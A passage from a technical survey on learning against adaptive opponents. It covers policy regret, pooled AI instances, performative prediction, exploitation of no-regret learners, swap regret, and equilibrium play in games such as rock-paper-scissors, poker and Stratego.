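Arora and colleagues also gave a strategy for facing an opponent who remembers only the last m rounds. The learner divides the contest into batches longer than m rounds and repeats one action throughout each batch. In the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch's action, but after that he behaves as if the learner had always played the current one. The learner gives each batch's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats the batch as a single round. Longer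 batches reduce the share of rounds affected by the previous action, but they also give the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. For the bandit problem, the best batch length grows as T^(1/3) and the policy regret as T^(2/3), where T is the total number of rounds.

For 100 lanes and 10,000 nights, putting the two earlier limits into their formula gives a policy regret of about 2,200 for a lone learner and about 770 for one with full information, again leaving out constants. So sharing still helps against an opponent with a short memory, but even with full information the guarantee is more than three times weaker than against an oblivious opponent.

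*Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proves that the T^(2/3) rate is unavoidable with full information, even if the opponent remembers only one round. In the paper's construction, the loss in each round depends on which action the learner took in the previous round, and switching actions adds extra loss. Seeing the losses of all current actions therefore gives the learner information about only one previous action, the one it took. To find out about another, the learner has to switch and incur the extra loss.

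Nguyen-Tang and Arora's later paper, *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), looks for conditions under which a learner can do better in contests where each move also changes the situation for the next. If the opponent has unlimited memory, sublinear policy regret is again impossible. Even if the opponent has a short memory and a fixed rule for reacting, learning can still be impractical, because the opponent may react in unrelated ways to similar policies, and the learner may have to try nearly all of them. With two actions, ten situations and five steps, there are about a million billion simple policies. If the opponent also reacts similarly to similar policies, the paper's algorithms achieve policy regret that grows only as √T.

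*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this rate to learners who see only part of the situation. The result requires that the opponent's memory be bounded or fade geometrically, and that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's response. The algorithm keeps one policy for a long stretch but drops it early if the data contradict the model behind it. It can improve on the T^(2/3) rate because the opponent's rule stays fixed, whereas the losses in Feng and Loh's construction change from round to round.

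*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead limits how strongly the opponent reacts. He may remember everything, provided the total influence of the past on his behaviour over T rounds is at most of order √T. In a contest of 10,000 rounds, that would allow him to react with full force in roughly 100. The freight company reacts with full force every night, which far exceeds the limit.

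Few real opponents would punish one early move for ever, especially at their own expense. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives some reason for optimism. It first shows that a learner may be unable to keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. In one game, a player who repeats the same action earns ½ each round. Switching after two identical actions earns 1, but the player then earns nothing until its last two actions match again. Repeating one action for ever is the best policy, yet it produces a large ordinary regret, because in every round a switch would have earned twice as much. Any player that keeps its ordinary regret low in this game earns almost nothing. The paper then proves that this conflict disappears when two players each pursue their own interests with algorithms that have low ordinary regret and change their behaviour only gradually,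 such as Exp3. A self-interested opponent may therefore be much easier to learn against than the worst case, though a regulator that withdraws a licence can closely resemble the freight company.

### Separate contests as experiments

These impossibility results concern a learner with only one history. An operator with many instances may have a thousand contests under way at once, each with its own history, and could use some of them to learn how opponents react to different policies. This might avoid the impossibility results, but that is an inference, and none of the works above proves it.

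Suppose a thousand freight companies follow the same rule and never communicate. The operator sends ten instances ahead, five starting at North and five at South. After two nights, the operator can see from the log that starting at North was a mistake, so the other 990 instances start at South. The five that started at North still lose 1 every night, but the average policy regret over 10,000 nights is about 50 per contest. If every instance had chosen its first gate by tossing a coin, the average would have been about 5,000.

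*Communication Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Ganguly and Aggarwal, 2021) gives the closest published guarantee. The guarantee covers M agents in M identical and independent environments, sharing their data through a central server. Total regret grows as √M, so regret per agent falls as 1/√M. A hundred agents would each have about a tenth of a lone agent's regret, and adding more agents would keep reducing it, with no floor like the full-information limit.

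An opponent with a fixed rule and a memory of m rounds fits the model if the learner treats its own last m actions as part of the current situation. With two gates and a memory of three nights, there are eight such situations. With 100 lanes and the same memory, there are a million, and the regret bound grows in proportion to that number. The model also requires that the learner can get from any situation to any other, which is possible if the opponent forgets old actions but not if he punishes one forever.

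The instances also need to try different things. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared ways of organising parallel learners on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. When every agent derived the same plan from the shared data, adding agents brought little or no improvement. The same happened when agents chose a new plan at random in every period, because none of them kept to a plan for long enough. The successful method gave each agent its own random seed, which kept its exploration consistent over time and different from the others'. Experiments on an adaptive opponent would need the same consistency, because an instance can see the opponent's settled response only after keeping to one policy for longer than the opponent's memory.

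This also limits how fast the copies can learn. If a regulator changes its rules only after observing a company's conduct for five years, copies running a thousand contests in parallel would still need five years to see how it responds. They could test many kinds of conduct in that time, but they would get no results sooner.

The experiments can fail altogether if the opponents are all one institution. Suppose one company owns all thousand freight firms and punishes the customs service everywhere if any instance starts at North. An operator that tests both gates is certain to trigger the punishment, so it does worse than one that guesses a single gate for all its instances and has an even chance of avoiding it.

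Companies that run experiments on their own platforms have a milder version of this problem. Jia and colleagues give the example of a ride-sharing firm that tries a new pricing algorithm on half its drivers. Those drivers change their behaviour, which affects the passengers available to the other half and makes the comparison between the two groups unreliable. In the researchers' model, an adversary chooses the rewards, and the result for each unit can depend on what the learner does with all the others. They prove that the worst-case expected regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, however many units there are. A policy that gives every unit the same option in each round achieves the best possible rate. More units can make very high regret less likely, but they don't improve the worst-case expected regret.

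Opponents that are separate institutions can still behave like one if they share information. In Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), people stay honest because they fear that cheating one member of the community will lead others to sanction them. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), people meet any particular partner only rarely, and a few never cooperate. Cooperation in this model collapses unless people can talk to each other. By analogy, an operator could test different policies on firms that never share information, but if the firms belong to a close trade association, it should expect a bad experience at one to affect its dealings with the rest.

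Opponents who never communicate can still link their contests if they cannot tell the instances apart, because what one instance does can then affect how they treat the others. Deb (2008), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, analyses two communities whose members meet at random and cannot verify each other's identities. A victim who doesn't know which individual cheated can punish everyone from the cheat's community. Deb compares this with a practice in medieval Europe, where a whole village could be liable for one villager's unpaid debt. A firm that has a bad experience with one instance of an AI system has even more reason to treat all the instances alike, because they run on the same weights. If the instances take turns dealing with the firm, it may punish each of them for what one tried.

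## When opponents respond to what has been learned

A firm that punishes every instance for what one of them tried is responding to what the instances did. People can also respond to what a system has learned about them, in which case the system may make a lesson false by acting on it. *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, made this argument about the statistical models governments used to choose economic policies.

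Economists had fitted these models to past data on how much households spend, how much firms invest and how prices move. To judge a new policy, they put it into the equations and calculated the result. Lucas objected that the equations described choices people had made while expecting the old policy. A new policy would change people's expectations and therefore their choices, so the equations would change too.

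One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that lets firms deduct part of the cost of new machines. The standard estimate of its effect assumed that firms expected any credit to be permanent. But governments often introduce these credits to encourage investment during a slump and then withdraw them. A firm that expects the credit to end next year has a much stronger reason to buy now, before machines return to full price. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the figure somewhat. A million more records of how firms behave under permanent credits would have made the standard estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error.

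Inflation is another example. A seller who sees the price of her product rise can't tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more whenever prices are higher than they expected, so high inflation and high output occur together in past data. A government that relied on this pattern and raised inflation permanently would get no lasting increase in output, because sellers would come to expect the higher inflation.

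Lucas credited the models with good short-term forecasts, which forecasters achieved partly by methods that resemble using a window of recent data. They rarely used data from before 1947, and they adjusted an equation when its recent errors all ran in one direction. He suspected that some of the drift they were correcting came from people adapting to changes in policy. A pool could likewise predict its opponents very well under its present policy but poorly under a different one. Lucas was more hopeful about policies that follow a fixed rule everyone understands, since people's expectations can then settle.

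### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes such situations with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and returns the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. The usual remedy for changing data is retraining, in which the operator repeatedly fits a new model to the latest data, deploys it and collects the resulting data.

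Suppose an AI system predicts each month what share of smugglers will use the North gate, and customs posts its inspectors accordingly. If the system predicted 0%, nobody would guard North and 90% of smugglers would use it. Each 10-point increase in the prediction brings more inspectors and lowers the actual share by 5 points. The system starts by predicting 90%, and the actual share falls to 45%. It retrains and predicts 45%, and the share rises to 67.5%. The next predictions are 67.5%, 56% and 62%, and they eventually settle at 60%. The model is then performatively stable, because a prediction of 60% leads to an actual share of 60% and retraining returns the same model.

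Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1.

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. Smoothness is a limit on how abruptly the slope of the error changes as the data or the model changes. Curvature is how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best fit. When the system measures error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, smoothness and curvature are equal and cancel out. The condition in the border example therefore depends only on the sensitivity, which is 0.5, so each round of retraining halves the distance to 60%. If every 10-point rise in the prediction drove away 10 points of smugglers, the sensitivity would be 1, and the predictions would alternate between 90% and 0% indefinitely.

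A sudden reaction can have the same effect. Suppose, essentially as in an example from the paper, that one gang sends everything through South whenever the predicted share for North is at least one half, and everything through North otherwise. Retraining then produces the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Each model fits the previous month's data perfectly but is completely wrong about the next month. No stable model exists, although always predicting one half would give only a quarter of the squared error. More instances wouldn't help, since every model already fits its data exactly.

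### Mixing past models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a solution to this problem that works however people react. The operator trains with a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and keeps every model it produces. For each prediction, the operator picks one of these models at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is approximately performatively stable, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no single model would have an average error lower by more than the average regret per round.

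The proof starts from the no-regret guarantee, which holds for any sequence of data, including data that depend on the model the operator has just deployed. The algorithm's models together therefore did almost as well on the data they produced as the best single model would have done on the same data. This is nearly the definition of stability, and the only remaining step is to show that sampling noise averages out.

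For the gang that reacts at one half, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest month's is enough to make the predictions settle. Starting from 0, they are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. This conflicts with the earlier advice about drift, which was that a large pool does best with a short window when an opponent changes for reasons of his own. If he is reacting to the model, a short window can keep the pool adjusting to changes that its own predictions caused.

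The operator of a large pool could run such a mixture by loading different past models onto different instances, provided that people react to the instance they deal with. But a larger pool does not narrow the gap faster, because the gap depends on how many models the operator has deployed one after another. If people take a month to react to each model, deploying a hundred models takes more than eight years.

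### Stable does not mean good

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might have produced better data. Suppose a bank predicts that 5% of its customers will default, so it charges low interest, and 5% default. If it had predicted 30%, it would have charged high interest, and 30% would have defaulted. Both predictions are stable, so a bank that starts by predicting 30% will keep confirming that prediction. If a thousand branches all charge the high rate, the bank will just have a thousand times as much data confirming it.

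In their 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work in which the stable model has the highest error of all possible models. Stability and ordinary regret both treat the data as fixed, whereas policy regret also counts how people would have reacted to a different model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when people react weakly and the error rises steeply away from the best fit, but the bank's customers react too strongly for that result to be of much use.

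To find out whether a better model exists, the operator has to learn how people react. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that in a simple case this takes only two rounds of retraining. Hardt assumes that the outcome is a fixed part, which he calls the stable signal, plus a multiple of the prediction. In the border example, the fixed part is 90%. The first three predictions were 90%, 45% and 67.5%, so they changed by −45 points and then by +22.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives the multiple, −0.5. The operator can then directly calculate the stable prediction, 60%, and how the smugglers would respond to any other prediction.

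Hardt also proves that retraining can converge under much stronger reactions if the operator adds a penalty for large predictions. With a sensitivity of 1, a suitable penalty would stop the alternation between 90% and 0% and bring the predictions to 30%. The operator can then correct for the penalty to recover the true stable value, 45%.

A pool can measure these changes more precisely than a lone instance. But Hardt notes that if the way smugglers react also changes from month to month, the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates their reaction. The method would also fail for the bank, because small changes around a 30% prediction may not reveal a second stable prediction at 5%.

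### Using one lesson everywhere at once

The number of instances that act on a lesson can affect how strongly people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast changes the economy more if its publisher has authority and reach. They give the modern example of a navigation service with millions of users, which can reshape traffic more than a service with fewer users.

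*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen after a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, a navigation system finds a faster country road, and so many drivers follow its advice that the country road becomes slower than the main road. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the main road takes 30 minutes however many cars use it, while the country road takes 20 minutes when empty and one more minute for every 50 cars. A thousand AI instances each guide one car.

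| Cars sent by the country road | Time on that road | Saving per car | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 250 | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,250 minutes |
| 500 | 30 minutes | none | none |
| 1,000 | 40 minutes | −10 minutes | −10,000 minutes |

The lesson is most valuable when a quarter of the instances use it. Independent drivers who each looked for the faster road would settle at 500 cars, where both roads take 30 minutes. No driver then has a reason to switch, and the lesson saves nobody any time. A single operator can do better by withholding the lesson from three-quarters of its instances, but this advantage comes from central control rather than faster learning.

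How widely the predictions are used can also determine whether retraining converges. Suppose that if customs followed the border prediction at every crossing, each additional 10 points in it would drive away 20 points of smugglers, and that this reaction is proportional to the share of crossings using the predictions. Retraining would then converge if fewer than half of the crossings used them and could fail to converge if more did. Proportionality is a simplification, since smugglers may not notice a small trial and may react suddenly once the practice becomes known.

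Several operators can cause the same trouble together. Farina and Perdomo discuss an earlier condition for many operators who retrain at once. It requires the square root of the sum of their squared ratios of sensitivity × smoothness / curvature to be below one. One operator with a ratio of 0.5 meets this condition, but four such operators do not, because the result is exactly one. Farina and Perdomo's own result does not need this condition. If every operator uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of all their past models is stable for any number of operators.

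A strong reaction is sometimes useful to the operator. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits people's current behavior, from steering, which changes their behavior to the operator's benefit. They measure a firm's capacity for steering by its performative power, the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. In a simple model that they report, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because customers who dislike one firm's algorithm can switch to the other. An AI system that runs all the navigation in a city could steer drivers in ways that one of several competing systems could not.

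Operators can also give people fewer updates to react to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare deploying every update immediately with refining a model privately on many samples and releasing it less often. The second approach needs more data but fewer releases, and it converges faster when reactions are strong. It suits a large pool, which has plenty of data, but it causes the delay described earlier.

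### An opponent who plays the learning rule

The smugglers and drivers in these examples react to the current model without caring what the next one will look like. An opponent with more at stake may choose its moves partly to influence what the learner learns. This opponent could be a person, a company or an AI agent trained to shape how others learn.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a game that two players repeat many times. One player, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other knows this and tries to earn as much as possible in total. The benchmark for the second player is the Stackelberg value, the most he could earn in a single round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner choose her best response.

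In the general-sum inspection game from earlier, for example, the individual violates a quarter of the time in equilibrium and earns 0 on average, although an uninspected violation earns him 2. Now suppose he violates at random, at a fixed rate of 24%. The inspector would lose 0.52 per round if she always inspected and 0.48 if she never did. A no-regret inspector therefore learns to stop inspecting almost entirely, and the individual then earns about 0.48 per round. As his violation rate rises toward 25%, his earnings approach 0.5, which is his Stackelberg value.

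Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent can do this against any no-regret learner, on the mild condition that none of the learner's actions is redundant. In a long enough contest, he can bring his average payoff as close as he likes to the Stackelberg value, which is never lower than his equilibrium payoff and is often higher. He needs to know the payoffs but not the learner's algorithm. In this example the inspector loses 0.5 per round, the same as in equilibrium, but because she learns, the violator can rely on her not inspecting.

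### Why a learner is safe when one side's gain is the other's loss

In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, the opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value, which equals the ordinary value of the game. In the two-gates game, for example, the smuggler must take at least 5,000 loads through one of the gates over 10,000 nights. An inspector who always stood at that gate would make at least 5,000 catches, and a no-regret inspector makes nearly as many. By the rough formula for a lone learner in the previous section, her shortfall is on the order of 140 catches.

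This holds even if the smuggler knows her algorithm and reacts to everything she does, as long as he can't predict her random choices. To mislead her about one gate, he has to send a load through the other, and that load counts towards what she could have caught there. Tossing a coin would give her a guarantee at least as good, but a no-regret inspector can also take advantage of a smuggler who keeps to a habit.

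### How an opponent can beat a learner by changing course

In general-sum games the opponent may be able to earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based algorithms, which almost always choose an action whose total past payoff is at or near the highest. Several of the most common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including standard versions of Exp3, which the cooperating instances in the previous section extended. They prove this with the following game, in which the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

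| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.01 stands for a small number that shrinks as the contest gets longer.)

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which earns him 2. But if he commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2. If he commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, no column gives him an average above 0. His Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

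He can do much better by changing his behaviour halfway through. Suppose the contest lasts 1,000 rounds, and he plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner chooses whichever column would have earned her the most so far.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 510 | −5 | −490 | 0 | Right |
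| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | – |

During the first half, the learner plays Left and the opponent earns nothing. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within a few rounds. Mid is now the best response, but its total is still about −500 and takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner plays Right until the end. The opponent earns 2 in nearly every one of these rounds and finishes with about 990, or almost 1 per round over the whole game, whose Stackelberg value is 0.

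The learner earned about 0 in total, and the best single column would have earned about the same, so her ordinary regret is about 0 and doesn't show that anything went wrong. But in the second half she could have earned 1 per round by playing Mid, and she didn't try it because of the records from the first half.

Counting only the last 100 rounds would have protected her here. Mid would have overtaken Right about 50 rounds after the switch, and the opponent would then have lost 2 per round for as long as he kept playing Bottom. But discarding old rounds does not work against every opponent. An inspector who always checks the gate that carried more loads over the last 100 nights will never catch a smuggler who keeps the same count and uses the other gate.

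### Swap regret

Deng and colleagues show that a stricter standard of learning, low swap regret, prevents this kind of loss. Swap regret measures how much more a learner could have earned by replacing every use of an action with another, choosing the replacement separately for each action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid and keeping Left would have earned her about 495 more, so her swap regret is about 495 even though her ordinary regret is close to zero.

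If a learner's average swap regret shrinks towards zero, an opponent who changes his behaviour over time can't earn more on average in the long run than the Stackelberg value, which is the most he could get by openly committing to one strategy. We can see why by grouping the rounds according to the action she took. Within each group, her action must be close to the best response to the opponent's average behaviour, or else replacing it would have earned her noticeably more. The opponent's average earnings in the group are therefore about what he would get by openly committing to that average behaviour, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

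With only two actions, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret, because the learner can only move everything to one action, move everything to the other, or exchange the two, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains. The inspector in the earlier game only decides whether to inspect, so low ordinary regret is enough to keep the violator from getting more than about 0.5 per round, whatever he tries.

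Mansour, Mohri and colleagues prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) that no weaker standard would be enough. For any learning algorithm that can incur a swap regret of R, they construct a game in which the opponent earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the contest. These games may be quite artificial, since the opponent has 2^N actions when the learner has N. Still, the result rules out a general defence that leaves swap regret high.

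This protection takes more experience. Mansour and colleagues cite a method with swap regret of order √(TN log N) over T rounds with N actions. For 100 lanes and 10,000 nights, that is about 2,150, ten times the earlier figure for ordinary regret. Both figures assume full information, so they already include the most that sharing could contribute within one contest.

Private information makes the problem harder. Suppose the inspector sees what type of vehicle is approaching, and the smuggler doesn't know which type she will see. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which an opponent can exploit a learner who runs a separate algorithm with low swap regret for each type. They define a stronger measure of regret that does protect the learner. Their method for keeping it low has to consider every plan that assigns an action to each type, which means 59,049 plans for three actions and ten types.

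### When the learner is a pool

Keeping the algorithm secret gives a pool little protection. The opponent can secure the Stackelberg value without knowing the algorithm, and the switch from Top to Bottom works against every mean-based learner. Against such a learner, he can predict the next choice from the past total for each action, so he needs to track only one number per action. It is less clear how well this describes a modern AI system trained on pooled experience. Training that gives all past records equal weight and favours whatever scored best overall would resemble a mean-based algorithm, but the theorems don't cover it.

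Deng and colleagues consider only a single learner, but their example can be extended to a thousand instances that play the game and choose according to shared totals. If one institution is the opponent in all thousand contests, it can mislead every instance with the same plan and earn about 990,000, instead of the 990 it would earn against one learner. The pool doesn't recover any sooner than a lone learner would, because its total for Mid falls a thousand times as far in the first half and then rises a thousand times as fast.

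If the opponents are independent and only one of them tries this, pooling protects the learner, because that opponent supplies one record in a thousand and hardly affects the totals. Keeping separate records for each opponent is otherwise the right way to deal with opponents who change at different speeds, but the operator would lose that protection by doing so.

A pool also lets an opponent mislead and profit at the same time. Suppose that in each round one institution plays Top in 501 trivial contests and Bottom in 499 important ones, and the shared log records the scores but not the stakes. Each round lowers the total for Mid slightly and the total for Left a lot, so every instance plays Right. If the trivial contests matter a hundredth as much to the institution as the important ones, it earns 998 per round from the important contests and loses about 10 in the trivial ones. The swap regret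 calculated from the log would be zero, because Right is the best response to the mixture of contests. The operator would notice the problem only if it analysed the important contests separately or weighted each record by its stakes.

Separate learners may be harder to control than a single pool. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) proves that an opponent who faces two or more no-regret learners is no longer guaranteed his Stackelberg value. In one of its examples, two learners each earn 1 when their choices match and 0 when they don't. Their algorithms settle into a three-round cycle of two matches and one mismatch. The opponent loses an average of 1/3 per round, although his Stackelberg value is 0 even if the learners respond in the way that is worst for him. The learners also do worse than they could, each averaging 2/3 per round when perfect coordination would earn 1.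 An operator that merges such learners into one pool could remove the mismatches, but the opponent would then face a single learner and regain the guarantee that Deng and colleagues proved.

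## Strategies that no adaptation can defeat

An opponent can mislead a pool only if the pool changes its behaviour in response to him. An operator can instead work out a strategy from the rules of the contest and have every instance follow it whatever its opponents do. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is safe if the strategy is an equilibrium strategy, as the coin toss was for the inspector at the two gates. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium strategy, although it often involves random choices.

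Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses each move with probability one-third wins, draws and loses equally often whatever the opponent does, so she averages 0, the value of the game. This holds even if the opponent knows her strategy, has studied a million earlier rounds and changes his play every time.

This strategy depends only on the rules, so it stays valid until they change. The operator doesn't need a window, and sharing the strategy a month late doesn't make it less accurate.

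### The price of safety

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, while the equilibrium strategy still earns 0. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, paper loses 1 a round until the learner adapts, so it takes four rounds of gains to offset each round of lag. With one round a day and new weights that arrive 30 days late, the opponent's habit would have to last more than 120 days for paper to earn more than the equilibrium strategy.

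A learner can hedge by playing paper with probability q and following the equilibrium strategy otherwise. The gain is 0.25q and the worst-case loss is q. A smaller q reduces both in proportion, so the habit still has to last four times as long as the lag for the learner to break even. The learner can do better than this by choosing its moves more carefully.

| Strategy | Gain against the habit | Worst-case loss | Rounds of gain to pay for one of lag |
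|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hedge with q = 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

The strategy in the third row never plays scissors, which loses to the opponent's favourite move, but it plays enough rock to limit its losses if he switches to scissors. It gains as much as the hedge at half the risk.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compared 43 programs, mostly from old programming competitions, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Random play averaged about 0 points a match, and always playing rock averaged about −610. The best program, Greenberg, averaged 288, and no other program beat it by more than about 4 points a match on average. Greenberg uses many methods to predict the opponent's next move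 and builds on an earlier winner that followed whichever of its strategies had worked best so far. It won by a lot with little apparent risk, but only against these opponents. When the researchers trained new learners against each program, the learners generally found larger weaknesses than the other programs had.

The same paper also contains some evidence for pooling. A neural network trained on games among 30 of the programs predicted 56% of moves in games among the remaining ones, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some lessons about opponents' habits can therefore carry over to entirely new opponents.

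### Learning an equilibrium from simulated games

In rock-paper-scissors, it is easy to work out by hand that a player should choose each move a third of the time. Most games are far too large for that, so developers often train game-playing systems by self-play. The system plays against copies of itself and learns from both sides of each game. All the data come from the rules and the system's own moves, so no outside opponent can distort them.

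Regret explains why this can lead to an equilibrium. If two learners play each other in a zero-sum game and each has an average regret of at most ε, the exploitabilities of their average strategies add up to at most 2ε. Each learner's regret limits how much more any fixed reply could have gained against the other's average play, and the bound is the sum of these two limits. If ε is 0.001, neither average strategy can lose more than 0.002 a round relative to the value of the game.

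This applies to the average over all rounds, but the latest strategies may keep cycling. In the gates game, when the inspector favours North, the smuggler learns to use South, then the inspector learns to favour South, and so on. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) dealt with this cycling in DeepNash, an agent for a board game in which the players hide the identities of their pieces. Their algorithm penalises each player for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes both players' strategies settle. The strategies they settle on become the new references, and the process repeats.

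They illustrate this with matching pennies, the gates game with coins, where at equilibrium both players choose heads 50% of the time. Both start from a reference that chooses heads 99.9% of the time, and they first settle at choosing it 90% and 26% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%.

Self-play benefits from enormous amounts of pooled experience. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos, a stronger Stratego agent than DeepNash, on 163 million games in a week, using 16 processors. A person playing ten games a day would need about 45,000 years to play that many. DeepNash needed about thirty times more games, and Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Because Stratego's rules don't change, the first training game is evidence about the same game as the last.

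### Measuring exploitability

In a small game, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. It holds the agent's strategy fixed, so the opponent faces an ordinary decision problem. It then works backwards from the end of every line of play to find the opponent's best reply. Caen and colleagues did this for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They ran an equilibrium-finding algorithm for a million iterations, until the strategy's exploitability fell below one millionth of a big blind, the standard unit of stakes in poker.

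In a larger game, researchers can train a second agent to beat a frozen copy of the first. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested their agent Solly this way in a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, until everyone else challenges the bid. In two-player games at $1 a hand, experienced Wall Street players won $4 from Solly over 100 hands, with a standard error of $10, so the two sides may have been equally good. The agent trained to exploit Solly won $12 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $3. This is a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more.

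A dedicated search can find a weakness that a hundred hands against experts fail to reveal. In Stratego, Perolat and colleagues note, calculating a best response is not feasible, so the evidence has to come from opponents who try to beat the agent.

### Poker and Stratego players who could adapt

In January 2017, the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, winning by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands (The Gradient, *Libratus*). The professionals looked for weaknesses throughout the match and found some, mostly bet sizes missing from the program's precomputed strategy. A separate algorithm analysed these weaknesses after each day's play (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*). According to co-developer Tuomas Sandholm, a supercomputer patched the three most important ones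 every night (eTeknix, *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros*).

According to another Carnegie Mellon University account, Libratus used the professionals' play to correct its own mistakes because exploiting theirs would have made it vulnerable if they changed strategy. The professionals might have dropped a habit by the next morning, but Libratus's corrections still held whatever they tried next. A pool could use its records in the same way. If an opponent finds a weakness in one instance, the operator can try to correct it in all of them.

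DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on an online Stratego platform in April 2022, which put it third among the site's human players. Ataraxos, a later and much stronger agent, won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. The researchers told Niemeijer that the agent would not adapt to him, and they spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare and look for weaknesses.

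A longer test comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one agent that played on the public ladder for two months without being updated. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. The player the community regards as the best ever won only 67 of 256 games against it.

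These agents kept winning without learning anything about the people they faced, which is strong evidence that pooled learning need not lose its value when opponents adapt. But these results don't prove that any of the agents is close to equilibrium, and some other agents that beat top players later proved exploitable. The winning margins also depended on human mistakes. In a symmetric game, a rival with its own equilibrium strategy would break even.

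### Exploiting habits without losing safety

Equilibrium play can profit from some of an opponent's mistakes. In poker, for example, an opponent who folds a very strong hand loses money even to a player who isn't looking for that mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play earns nothing from mistakes, because every move does equally well against a player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. A player who adapts to an opponent's mistakes can gain much more than one who sticks to equilibrium play.

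In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to exploit weak play while staying close to equilibrium against strong play. One part of the agent's neural network summarises each earlier hand against the current opponent, and another combines the summaries. The agent's training opponents included deliberately weak players and earlier versions of itself. The table shows average winnings against weak opponents in Leduc hold'em, in big blinds per hand. The last column shows the maximum possible winnings against each opponent, averaged across opponents.

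| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem without past hands | AlphaExploitem with past hands | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
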